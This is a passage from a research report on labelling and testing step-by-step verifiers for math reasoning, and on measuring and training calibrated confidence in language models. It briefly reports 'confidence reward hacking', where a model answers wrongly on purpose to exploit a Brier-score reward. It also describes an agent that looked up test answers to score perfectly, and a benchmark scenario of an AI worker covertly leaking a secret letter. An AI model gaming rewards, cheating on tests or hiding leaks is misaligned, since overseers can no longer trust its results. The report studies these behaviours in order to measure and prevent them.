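| Wrong, but repaired in 20% of rollouts | 0.20 | 0.83 | above 0.99 |
| Sound, but only 10% of rollouts succeed | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.03 |

With more rollouts, the sound step is nearly always labelled correct, but the wrong step is almost certain to be labelled correct too. Soft labels avoid the all-or-nothing rule but score the wrong step higher than the sound one. A stricter threshold doesn't help either. With enough rollouts, a rule that at least 15 per cent must succeed would accept the wrong step and reject the sound one almost every time.

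Rollouts measure how likely a particular model is to solve the problem from a given step, which depends on the model as well as the step. Part of the label noise is therefore bias, as defined earlier for repeated errors, and doesn't average out.

Correct steps that follow a mistake will often get the label 0 too. "74 − 59 = 15" is correct arithmetic, but few rollouts that continue from it will reach 5. Anyone who wants a verifier to flag only the multiplication has to stop labelling at the first error or label the later steps some other way.

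### How often the labels are wrong

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) looked for both faults in real data. They used ProcessBench, which contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. Four models each made eight rollouts from every step, and the researchers compared the first step with no successful rollout to the one people had marked. The rollouts placed the error too early mostly on questions the model rarely solved. Qwen 2.5 Math 7B placed it too late mostly on questions it usually solved, which fits the idea that it was repairing mistakes. A Llama model's late placements were spread more evenly.

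A stronger model doesn't necessarily give better labels. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from eight rollouts with human labels, using the *F1 score*, which is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of steps the method assigns to a class that actually belong to it) and recall (the share of steps in that class that the method finds). A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters and no instruction tuning scored highest, at 0.698, while a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters scored 0.549. One likely reason is that the larger model corrects more of the mistakes it is given.

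### Discarding rollouts that repair the step

Xie and colleagues correct the labels in two stages. First, a language model reads each successful rollout and checks whether a later step explicitly corrects the step being tested. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. In the pens problem, a rollout that continues "74, no, that should be 84" would no longer count in favour of the multiplication.

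If this check caught nine out of ten repairs, the wrong step's success rate would fall from 20 to 2 per cent. The chance of a false hard label would fall from 0.83 to 0.15 with 8 rollouts, but it would still be 0.48 with 32, so even a few missed repairs matter when there are many rollouts. The check also misses silent repairs, where the model carries on with the right number.

With rollouts from a general 7-billion-parameter model, the first stage raised the F1 of the labels from 0.521 to 0.685. That was the largest gain with a checking model of the same size. The smallest gain, from 0.698 to 0.731, was for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

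The second stage deals with sound steps labelled 0. After a first round of training, the verifier scores all its training steps. Where its score differs from the label by more than a set threshold, the score replaces the label, and training starts again. Xie and colleagues did this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If a sound step is labelled 0 but the verifier scores it at 0.85, because it resembles many sound steps on easier problems, its new label is 0.85. But a verifier that has already learned to give low scores on hard problems will score the step low too, so the false label will remain.

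They then tested their verifiers on ProcessBench, where a verifier must identify the first wrong step in a solution or mark the whole solution as correct. The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of the verifier's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one. A verifier that accepts every solution scores zero, and one with accuracies of 90 and 30 per cent scores 45.

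The verifier trained on raw rollout labels averaged 30.4. Discarding repaired rollouts raised this to 44.3, and the second stage raised it to 57.4. (The two accuracies given for the middle verifier imply an average nearer 47, which doesn't change the order.) *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) reports a similarly low 27.7 for its own verifier trained on rollout labels.

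Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an earlier verifier whose developers filtered its rollout labels with a strong language model, scored 73.5. It was trained on about 1.5 million samples. Xie and colleagues trained their verifiers on 128,000, and they attribute most of the remaining gap to this difference. Their scores were still rising at 128,000 samples, but they didn't train on more, so it's unknown how much of the gap comes from the labels.

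### Adjusting for the difficulty of the question

Ding and colleagues divide a step's success rate by the model's success rate on the whole question and cap the result at 1, so they need no outside judge. Suppose the model solves the hard problem in 12 per cent of attempts and the pens problem in 90 per cent. The sound step's label becomes 0.10/0.12, or 0.83, and the wrong step's becomes 0.20/0.90, or 0.22, so the sound step now ranks higher, as it should. The correction can't reorder two steps in the same problem, because it divides both by the same number.

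They use these adjusted labels only near the apparent error, at most two steps before it, and hard labels elsewhere. They also leave out questions that the model seldom solves. For the remaining questions, they save computation by treating every step as correct when the final answer is right and making rollouts only for traces with wrong answers. At eight rollouts per step, this avoids 80 rollouts for each ten-step trace with a right answer. They estimate that the method needs 6 per cent of the usual computation, but it will miss wrong steps in traces that end correctly.

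A 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on 197,000 of these samples scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the same base model trained on human labels. The improvement from 19.9 to 59.1 described in the paper's abstract doesn't measure the value of cleaner labels, because the 19.9 comes from asking an untrained model to judge the steps.

### A model of the noise that leaves out the bias

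Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, study verifiers for problems with images. Starting from the same formula, 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ, they ask how far to trust a hard label of 1 when only a few rollouts succeeded. They call such a label unreliable if the true success rate *q* is below a chosen threshold. If the threshold is 20 per cent and every value of *q* is equally likely beforehand, a label based on 1 success in 16 rollouts has an 88 per cent chance of being unreliable, compared with 0.3 per cent for 8 successes in 16.

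This describes sampling error well, but it defines noise by the success rate instead of by whether the step is correct, so the model cannot represent the bias. With a threshold of 15 per cent, the wrong step in the earlier example counts as reliably right and the sound one as unreliable.

The experiments are still useful. Li and colleagues rank traces by a score that favours a mixture of right and wrong steps, and high success rates among the steps labelled right:

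score = [*p*(1 − *p*) + 0.05] × *R*

Here *p* is the share of steps labelled right and *R* is the average success rate of those steps. A trace with 60 per cent of its steps labelled right and an average success rate of 0.5 scores 0.145, while one with every step labelled right and an average of 0.9 scores 0.045. One verifier did slightly better when trained on the top-scoring tenth of 565,000 traces than on the full set, with F1 scores of 65.5 and 65.1 on a test with human labels.

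Hard labels also worked better than soft ones, scoring 65.1 compared with 61.5 for the same model. Li and colleagues suggest that soft labels make the verifier fit sampling noise. The bias could also explain the difference. With 16 rollouts, the sound step on the hard problem gets a hard label of 1 about 81 per cent of the time, but its soft label averages 0.10. Requiring at least two successes instead of one lowered the score to 64.3, and requiring at least three lowered it to 63.0, as one would expect if the stricter rules rejected sound steps on hard problems.

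### Labels from people, judges and proof checkers

Human labels don't depend on what a model would do next, but they take a long time to produce. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 500 hours of work on 1,860 steps from solutions to olympiad-level problems, or about 16 minutes a step. At that rate, the roughly one million steps in Xie and colleagues' training data would take about 270,000 hours, though easier problems would go faster. The time may still be justified for a smaller set. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a verifier trained on automatically guessed labels had a very low F1 on ProcessBench, and concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for locating errors.

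Annotators also have to decide what counts as an error. Pandit and colleagues mark every step that depends on an earlier mistake as wrong. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts read the whole proof and separate fatal errors from recoverable ones, such as slips in notation. They did this because the first error in a proof is often trivial, and annotators who stop there can miss a fatal one later.

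A strong language model can judge steps more cheaply than people can, but the labelling still takes considerable compute. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 17 billion tokens for one project. Weak judges accept almost everything. In Ding and colleagues' comparison, an untrained 7-billion-parameter model accepted every sound solution to the grade-school problems but found only 15.5 per cent of the first errors. The verifier also learns to miss the errors its judge misses, and a test can hide this. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that using one family of judges for both training and evaluation makes the test circular.

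Combining a judge with rollouts and keeping only the labels on which they agree removes many errors, but it also discards data. Suppose a judge accepts 20 per cent of wrong steps and 90 per cent of sound ones, and errs independently of the rollouts. With 8 rollouts, the two methods agree on 30 per cent of such wrong steps and 56 per cent of such sound steps. Among the labels kept, the share that are false falls from 43 to 8 per cent for sound steps, but only from 83 to 55 per cent for wrong steps, because the rollouts accept so many of them. Discarding repaired rollouts first would make the agreement much more informative.

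Formal proof checkers can label steps without sampling. *VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026) describes FoVer, a 2025 method by Kamoi and colleagues that labels steps in logic problems with Z3 and steps in mathematical proofs with Isabelle, then trains a verifier on those labels. According to *VeriBound*, the verifier also improved on ordinary mathematics and on questions in everyday language, which neither program can check directly.

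*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey et al., 2026) explains that formal proofs are easy to check because each statement has one meaning and each part lists what it depends on. The hard part is translating ordinary reasoning into that form. A checker can confirm that a translated step is valid without showing that it matches the original, so if the translation fixes a mistake, the flawed original step will be labeled correct.

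*VeryTrace* (2026) translates reasoning traces into a compilable language and checks their structure and constraints. On the grade-school part of ProcessBench, it wrongly accepted 9.7 per cent and wrongly rejected 11.4 per cent. The number of checks grows with the number of steps. A calculator is enough to label each line of arithmetic in a problem like the one about pens.

### How good the best verifiers are

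*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a 14-billion-parameter verifier that scores 75.8 on ProcessBench, one of the highest scores among trained verifiers published in 2026. The verifier writes an explanation before giving its verdict and, unlike most verifiers, sees its own verdicts on earlier steps and the text of later ones. The abstract reports a 5.4-point lead over strong baselines, but the paper's results also list GenPRM, an older 7-billion-parameter verifier, at 74.3. Pandit and colleagues report 78.3 for a 72-billion-parameter trained verifier from 2025.

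In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, showing the verifier later steps reduced the share of cases in which it named the wrong step from 37.6 to 15.7 per cent, largely because it stopped marking useful detours as errors. But if the model later repairs a false step, the verifier may count that step as correct, just as rollout labels do. It may also infer from an implausible final answer that something went wrong.

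General models with no special training can do better. Zhang and colleagues list a ProcessBench score of 87.9 for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. Zhou and colleagues note that verifiers trained on older models can soon fall behind newer general ones.

ProcessBench is also fairly easy by current standards. The 72-billion-parameter verifier scored 78.3 on it but only 37.3 on Pandit and colleagues' set of olympiad-level solutions. The best general model they tested, GPT-5, scored 69.7 on that set. Weaker verifiers failed mainly by marking nearly every step as correct.

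Kong and colleagues tested newer models on 888 undergraduate and doctoral-level proofs that experts had judged. In the last column, a rejection counts only if the model's explanation also matched the experts' findings.

| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
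| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Even the best two models found the right fault in little more than half the invalid proofs. Stronger models have come out since the study appeared in July 2026, so these figures probably understate what is now possible. The gap between the last two columns matters for training whichever model is used, because a right verdict with a wrong explanation trains a verifier to detect the wrong thing.

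Kong and colleagues also trained their own 35-billion-parameter verifier on about 2,000 expert annotations. Most of the annotated proofs contained errors, which would have trained the verifier to reject proofs too readily, so they added about 1,200 proofs that models had repaired using the experts' suggestions. With eight passes over each proof, the verifier scored 82.1 on held-out proofs, well above GPT-5.5's score. That score measures only its verdicts on whole proofs and isn't comparable with the ProcessBench figures.

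### The verifier's own uncertainty

A verifier that writes out its reasoning can also reach different verdicts on the same step when sampled repeatedly. Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, used this variation to predict when a verdict is wrong. They had a 72-billion-parameter model judge 1,152 steps from solutions to competition problems, writing ten critiques of each step, each ending in a verdict. They then averaged the probabilities of "error" and "no error" over the ten critiques and calculated the entropy of the averaged distribution.

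This entropy ranked wrong verdicts above right ones with an AUROC of 0.68. Asking the model how likely its verdict was to be true gave an AUROC of 0.33, worse than chance. The judge was right on only 77 per cent of steps. Marking every step as sound would have been right on 89 per cent, because only 129 steps contained errors.

They then split the entropy into two parts with the standard formula for ensembles, using the critiques in place of different models. They call the disagreement between critiques epistemic and the average entropy within each critique aleatoric, and liken the aleatoric part to disagreement between human labellers.

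Suppose seven critiques give the step a 99 per cent chance of containing an error and three give it 1 per cent. The total entropy is 0.61, of which 0.56 comes from disagreement between critiques and 0.06 from uncertainty within them. If all ten critiques gave 70 per cent, the total would again be 0.61, but all of it would come from uncertainty within the critiques and count as noise.

Disagreement between critiques predicted wrong verdicts almost as well as total entropy did. Ye and colleagues conclude that most of the errors they identified come from the judge's lack of knowledge and not from noisy labels. Splitting the entropy can't really support this conclusion. A critique that argues for a verdict usually makes that verdict nearly certain, so almost all the entropy will count as disagreement between critiques, whatever its cause. The critiques also all come from one model, and the calculation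 doesn't involve human labellers. If the judge makes the same mistake in every critique, both the disagreement between critiques and the uncertainty remaining after each one are close to zero.

Zhou and colleagues found that a judge's leaning towards accepting or rejecting a step shows up in its hidden state just before it starts to write about that step. By changing the hidden state at that point, they could make the judge stricter or more lenient. Some critiques may therefore justify a verdict the model had already settled on, which is another reason for caution. Making a judge stricter also made it reject more sound solutions, so they trained a probe to predict whether a solution was sound, then made the judge more lenient if it was predicted to be sound and stricter if not.

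Repeated verdicts can still be useful. Barkallah and colleagues accept a proof only if every run accepts it. If runs are independent and a judge detects a certain flaw in 40 per cent of them, at least one of eight runs will detect it 98 per cent of the time. But if the judge also rejects a sound proof in 3 per cent of runs, at least one of eight will reject that proof 22 per cent of the time. The rule therefore suits cases where accepting a bad proof is worse than discarding a good one.

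Kong and colleagues used the entropy of a verifier's repeated verdicts to decide which proofs to send to experts. This reserves the experts' time for doubtful cases, but they never see a flawed proof that the verifier accepts every time. Also sending them a random sample of the proofs with unanimous verdicts would expose some of those mistakes.

### Telling error detection from predicting difficulty

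A verifier can score well by recognizing hard problems, because wrong steps are more common in them. Suppose it gives every step of an easy problem a score of 0.9 and every step of a hard one 0.3. If 5 per cent of the steps in easy problems and 30 per cent of those in hard ones are wrong, and the two groups have the same number of steps, its AUROC is 0.72. Within any one problem, all steps get the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. Calculating the AUROC separately for each problem would reveal this, as would comparing the verifier with a predictor given only the question.

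Sound solutions to hard problems are another good test. ProcessBench includes them, but its F1 score combines accuracy on sound solutions with accuracy on flawed ones. The table shows the two accuracies separately for five verifiers built on Qwen 2.5 mathematics models with 7 billion parameters. Omni-MATH is the hardest of the benchmark's four parts.

| Training labels | Sound solutions accepted, grade-school | Sound solutions accepted, Omni-MATH | First errors found, Omni-MATH |
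|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rollouts (Xie and colleagues) | 93% | 55% | 13% |
| Rollouts after both corrections (Xie and colleagues) | 95% | 62% | 33% |
| Rollouts adjusted for difficulty (Ding and colleagues) | 91% | 53% | 38% |
| Human labels | 95% | 86% | 30% |
| Rollouts filtered by a strong judge | 96% | 83% | 55% |

The first three verifiers reject between 38 and 47 per cent of the sound solutions to the hardest problems, while the one trained on human labels rejects 14 per cent. Ding and colleagues' verifier has a slightly higher overall score than the one trained on human labels, but it rejects far more sound solutions. Solutions to harder problems are also harder to check, which may explain some of these rejections, but the verifier trained on human labels checked the same solutions. One would expect this pattern if the other verifiers' training labels gave too little credit to sound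 steps on hard problems.

Traces with a wrong step but a right answer test for the opposite fault. In the pens problem, a verifier should flag the claim that twelve pens make a gross, even though the trace ends with the right answer, 5. Training on final answers alone makes it more likely to accept such steps. To measure the effect, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) replaces 5 to 20 per cent of the correct traces in its training data with traces that contain errors but are still labelled "correct".

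Xie and colleagues show both faults in individual traces. In one, the verifier trained on raw rollouts gave a score of only 0.40 to a correct conversion of 212 in base 3 to 23 in base 10. In another, it gave 0.89 to the claim that 481 is prime, though 481 is 13 × 37. After both corrections, the conversion scored 0.89 and the claim about 481 scored 0.36.

Pairs of traces that differ in a single step provide a more controlled test. Changing "7 × 12 = 84" to "7 × 12 = 74" leaves the problem and its difficulty the same, so only a verifier that checks the multiplication will score the two traces differently. PRMBench, another common benchmark, similarly inserts errors into correct solutions, and Zhang and colleagues' verifier scored 74.6 on it. Pandit and colleagues caution that inserted errors may not resemble those models make naturally, so this test should accompany one on unedited traces.

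Choosing the best of several answers is a much weaker test, because a verifier can do well by recognizing traces that look likely to succeed, without locating a single error. Xie and colleagues used their verifiers to pick one of eight answers from a 14-billion-parameter model. The verifier trained on raw rollout labels reached 71.5 per cent accuracy, slightly below the 72.7 per cent from a single greedy answer. After both corrections, accuracy rose to 75.9 per cent, but taking the most common answer gave 75.8 per cent.

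The test traces should come from the model whose work the verifier will check. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that verifiers trained on one generation of models do poorly on answers from the next, so a verifier that passes these tests needs testing again when the model it checks changes.

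## Reporting a probability that means what it says

When a system reports "67 per cent confident", the figure might mean that this answer has a 67 per cent chance of being acceptable, that another run would give the same answer 67 per cent of the time, or that some event in the question has a 67 per cent chance of happening. A number that is accurate for one of these probabilities can be badly wrong for another.

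### Three probabilities

Suppose a model asked to name one princess in *Frozen* answers Elsa in 67 per cent of runs, Anna in 32 per cent and Olaf in 1 per cent. Elsa and Anna are both princesses, so an answer has a 99 per cent chance of being acceptable, although another run has only a 67 per cent chance of answering Elsa. A user who saw "67 per cent confident" would expect about one answer in three to be wrong, but only one in a hundred is.

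A forecast involves three different probabilities. Suppose a company has a 12 per cent chance of defaulting on its debts within a year, and a model asked whether it will default answers "no" in 99 per cent of runs. The probability of default is 12 per cent, the probability that "no" is right is 88 per cent, and the probability that another run would repeat "no" is 99 per cent.

Researchers often use different measures of a model's confidence interchangeably. *Not One Belief* (2026) tracks several separately, including the confidence a model states, the likelihood of the answer's tokens, and *P(True)*, the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true or false. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement between runs with stated confidence and P(True), using GPT-4.1 mini on 50 difficult science questions. Agreement had the highest rank correlation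 with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True)), but stated confidence was best for choosing which questions to leave unanswered. With so few questions, either result could be due to chance.

In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured how these numbers change as the number of right answers grows. They built 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers each. Questions of the same type share a template, such as asking for someone who won a certain award between two dates, and a wider date range includes more winners. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 70B.

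| Measure | One right answer | Six right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| Agreement between runs | 51.3% | 35.9% |
| Stated confidence | 94.8% | 92.3% |
| P(True), with other candidate answers shown | 88.1% | 87.8% |

Accuracy rose by 14 points, but agreement fell by 15 because the model's valid answers differed. Agreement fell by only 6 points for the 8-billion-parameter version, which had probably learned fewer of the answers. The last two measures hardly changed, but they were far too high throughout.

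Wang and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of several likely answers. For the princesses this gives 67 + 32 + 1 = 100 per cent, close to the right figure. The method ranked answers better on their mixed questions, probably because a model that lacks the knowledge usually scatters its guesses over many unlikely answers. But it fails when a model divides its probability between one right answer and one wrong one. A model that splits 67 to 33 between 5 and 3 on the pens problem also gets 100 per cent.

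### What good calibration leaves out

The usual test of a reported probability is its calibration. A common measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It groups answers by their reported confidence, finds the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's size.

A method can have a low ECE without separating reasoning errors from aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose a journal accepts 24 per cent of its submissions, and a forecaster gives every paper a 24 per cent chance of acceptance. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated but gives all the papers the same forecast, even if some are borderline cases that nobody could predict and others have a fatal flaw on the first page.

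A stricter property, *multicalibration*, requires calibration within groups too, such as theoretical papers and applied ones. The forecaster would fail this requirement if the groups had different acceptance rates. Even multicalibration wouldn't show whether the probability for a single paper was right. Most datasets can't show that either, because they record one outcome per case, and a paper's acceptance is compatible with almost any probability.

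### A benchmark with exact probabilities

Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *ProbabilityBench* by inventing the cases. They built three simulated worlds, set the probability of every underlying fact, and wrote a fixed rule that turns the facts into an outcome. They then give a model a short memo that leaves out some of the facts. To get the exact probability of an outcome given the memo, they add up the probabilities of all the hidden situations that would produce both the memo and the outcome, then divide by the total probability of all the situations that would produce the memo.

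The first world concerns peer review, where acceptance depends on eight qualities of the paper and a hidden adjustment that represents differences between reviewers. The second concerns companies that may default. The third is an audit of an AI worker that may be leaking a secret letter by placing it at a certain position in a file name. The probabilities in this third world are easy to work out by hand.

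The worker leaks the letter in half of all cases and otherwise fills the position at random. Suppose the memo reveals only that the secret letter lies between *a* and *h*, and the file name has an *h* at the critical position. If the worker leaked the letter, the chance of seeing an *h* there was 1/8. If it didn't, the chance was 1/26. The probability of a leak is therefore

(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/26) = 26/34 = 0.765

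If the letter at that position fell outside the range, the probability would be zero. The critical position isn't in the memo, so a model has to infer it from examples.

Each world has three versions that hide progressively more information. With all eight business factors visible, the best possible forecaster would be wrong about default in 2.6 per cent of cases. Hiding the company's cash buffer raises this to 10.8 per cent, and also hiding its upcoming debt repayments raises it to 16.7 per cent. The memos use one fixed phrase or numerical format for each visible fact, so the wording neither adds nor removes information about the outcome. They also contain irrelevant details, such as the number of charts in a filing.

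When the exact probability is known, avoidable error can be measured separately from irreducible uncertainty. Suppose the true chance of default is 12.3 per cent and a model reports 30 per cent. Its average log loss is 0.46, of which 0.37 is irreducible and 0.09 is avoidable (the KL divergence). With only one recorded outcome, the worse forecast can score better. If the company defaults, the model's loss is 1.20, while a forecaster who reported the true probability has a loss of 2.10.

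### How sixteen models scored

Dai and colleagues tested eight ordinary language models and eight *decision models*, which return a probability for a stated event instead of writing text. The researchers gave each model 25 memos with their outcomes, then tested it on 900 new cases per world, using the version that hides a moderate amount of information.

GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average KL divergence in peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. Both are far more expensive than the decision models. Perplexity Decider, the cheapest model in every world, costs 2 cents per million input tokens, while Sonnet 5.5 costs 2 dollars plus a charge for output. Across the three worlds, 14 results were the best available at their price, and 10 of those came from decision models. These rankings are based on averages and don't account for whether the differences are statistically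 significant.

More examples didn't always help. In peer review, the decision model Jev improved from 0.248 with no examples to 0.203 with 50, while GPT-5.6 Luna worsened from 0.199 to 0.411. With 50 examples, Luna did worse than if it had given every paper the overall acceptance rate, which would score about 0.36 by a calculation from the benchmark's published entropies.

The scores also depend on how extreme probabilities are capped. To keep the KL divergence finite, Dai and colleagues raise any probability below 0.001 to 0.001 and lower any above 0.999 to 0.999. This affected 1,149 of 42,300 forecasts, 731 of them from DeepSeek V4 Flash, so a different limit would change that model's score the most.

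Exact probabilities can also expose cheating. In one test, an agent with access to the test answers wrote a program to predict defaults. The program looked up the answer for each memo and got every outcome right, although the best possible forecaster would expect to get only 97.5 per cent right. Scored against the exact probabilities, the program's decisions had an expected accuracy of 96.1 per cent.

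A model may have a high KL divergence even if its reported probabilities accurately reflect its uncertainty, because the rules are invented and it may not have worked them out from 25 examples. The benchmark also uses only yes-or-no outcomes and template text, so it tests estimates of an event's probability but not whether an open-ended answer is acceptable.

### Errors in the measuring tools

Dai and colleagues also tested a standard multicalibration measure by giving it the true probability of every case. The correct error was therefore zero, but the measure gave a positive error at every sample size they tried.

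Chance variation in the outcomes gives even a perfect forecaster some apparent error. If 100 papers each have a 24 per cent chance of acceptance, the number accepted will typically differ from 24 by about 4. The measure reports the largest gap across about 50 groups and ten levels of probability, so it selects the largest of these chance deviations. This false error shrinks as the sample grows. Anyone using such a measure should compare the model's score with what a perfect forecaster would score on a sample of the same size, instead of with zero.

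One common method estimates irreducible error by checking whether similar cases have different outcomes. In peer review and credit risk, its estimates were often too high even with 4,000 cases, because the nearest case wasn't similar enough. Such an overestimate makes avoidable mistakes look like aleatoric uncertainty, so a developer might stop improving a model too early.

Recording several outcomes for each case helps, but a few aren't enough to reveal the spread of true probabilities. Suppose every case in a group has a probability of one half of a positive outcome. With two outcomes per case, a quarter of the cases will have no positive outcomes, half will have one and a quarter will have two. Someone who took each case's share of positive outcomes as its true probability would wrongly conclude that the probabilities differ between cases.

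### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that this reward ignores stated confidence, so it doesn't discourage confident mistakes. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that a model trained this way will be overconfident. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models from early 2025 often stated more than 85 per cent confidence in wrong answers, and that longer reasoning raised this confidence further.

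The alternative is to reward the confidence too, using a *proper scoring rule*, a score that is best on average when the stated probability is the true one. The *Brier score* is the squared distance between the stated confidence *q* and the result, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

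Only the first term on the right depends on *q*, and it is zero when *q* equals *p*.

If this score is the only reward, a model can do better by deliberately answering wrongly. A model that tries to answer correctly and accurately reports a 60 per cent chance of success receives an average penalty of 0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence receives none. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this *confidence reward hacking*. Adding one point for a right answer removes the incentive, because a model that accurately reports its chance *p* of being right then earns an average reward of *p*², which rises with *p*.

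If the Brier penalty counts three times as much as the point for a right answer, a model that honestly reports its probability *p* of being right earns an average reward of *p* − 3*p*(1 − *p*), which is negative whenever *p* is below two thirds. The model would score higher by answering such questions wrongly on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues show that the penalty's weight must not exceed the point for a right answer, and they observed selective hacking on practical datasets when the reward allowed it.

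In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B with the safe version of this reward, 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one. Average stated confidence fell from 87 to 40 per cent, much closer to the model's accuracy of about 36 per cent, and the ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049. Calibration still varied across datasets. The ECE was 0.033 on one set of questions but 0.211 on TriviaQA, where the trained model was right 68 per cent of the time and stated an average confidence of only about 48 per cent. Overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others, so the overall figure can make calibration look better than it is on individual datasets.

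They also trained a model to write a marker in its reasoning when it was unsure. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. After training, about 85 per cent of answers with a marker were wrong, compared with 41 per cent of those without. Accuracy rose from 18 to 29 per cent, but the share of responses with a proper final answer line also rose, from 59 per cent to nearly all, so some of the gain may come from better formatting.

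Guo and colleagues call a wrong answer "epistemic" if its stated confidence is above 50 per cent and "aleatoric" otherwise. By this count, training raised the aleatoric share of errors from 8 to 65 per cent. Under this report's definition, both kinds of error are epistemic when the question has one right answer. If a model wrongly answers that each classroom gets 3 pens, lowering its stated confidence from 90 to 40 per cent gives a more honest report, but the question still has only one right answer.

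### Training on the spread of answers

In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (March 2026), Jenane, Walha and colleagues trained a model to state its probability of error. For each training question, they sampled several answers and measured how much their meanings differed, using the eigenvalue-based entropy described earlier. They converted each entropy into a probability of error with *Platt scaling*, which fits an S-shaped curve to answers already marked right or wrong. They then rewarded the model for stating a number close to that probability. After training, the model can estimate its uncertainty without repeated sampling.

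The table compares Qwen 2.5 7B before and after training, and includes a version trained with the Brier score. All three models wrote out their reasoning before stating a number.

| Training | ECE, trivia | AUROC, trivia | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 0.66 | 22.3% | 0.62 |
| Brier score | 15.7% | 0.83 | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| Entropy target | 7.2% | 0.82 | 3.2% | 0.67 |

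The entropy target gave much better calibration than the Brier score, including on math problems unlike the training questions, but it didn't rank errors any better. The Brier version may be weakly calibrated partly because a model that nearly always states 90 per cent rarely tries other values, so it has little chance to learn when they earn a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this problem and proposes first training the model on a wide range of confidence values.

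A target based on spread also has the faults of spread. The curve would assign about the same probability of error to the pens question and the princesses question, and a low probability to an error the model repeats. Jenane and colleagues tested mostly questions with a single right answer, where the first fault seldom appears.

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) changes the spread of a model's answers by rewarding right answers that agree with each other and wrong answers that differ. If the model then repeats the same wrong answer less often, entropy becomes a better warning sign of error. On questions with several right answers, this training would presumably also teach the model to settle on one, making the spread an even worse measure of ambiguity.

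### When randomness is wanted

Sometimes a user wants the output to vary, as when they ask for a coin flip. Even then, the frequencies over many runs often don't match the probabilities the model states.

In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek ten such tasks. Every answer was a possible outcome, but both models answered "heads" to every coin flip and "4" to every roll of a die, even when the prompt asked for a fair coin or die. GPT-4.1 gave "heads" a probability of 0.999 for the fair coin. The KL divergence between its answer distribution and the true odds is 2.76, whereas a stated probability of 50 per cent would have a divergence of zero.

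Gu, De and colleagues tested this at greater length in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (April 2026). They asked models for one random value at a time, repeated the request 1,024 times and compared the results with the requested distribution. All the models they report failed badly. Neither changing the temperature nor removing the written reasoning fixed this. Post-training seems to make the problem worse. When asked for a digit from 0 to 9, Qwen3 8B gave one digit a probability of 66 per cent, while the version without post-training gave no digit more than 14 per cent.

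The failure can have practical consequences. Gu and colleagues asked models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random, with equal probability. An attacker who knows the inspection odds should succeed 75 per cent of the time if the guard follows that instruction. The attacker would succeed 96.6 per cent of the time against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9 per cent against two other Gemini models, because they almost never inspected certain servers. The models could work out that equal probabilities were best but didn't act on it.

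Gu and colleagues found that Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or more could convert a random number in the prompt into the requested kind of outcome, whether the outcomes were meant to be equally likely or to follow a bell curve. Letting models run code also helped, but only if the random number generator started from a different value each time.

Counting runs is therefore a poor way to estimate the probability of an event. Asking the model for the probability directly and checking it against outcomes is better. If a task needs a random choice, the random number should come from outside the model.

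### Choosing what to do

A probability is useful if it changes a decision, such as whether to answer. Tan, Lin and colleagues describe a scoring scheme from Kalai and colleagues that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. Answering has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right is above *t*. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the threshold is 75 per cent.

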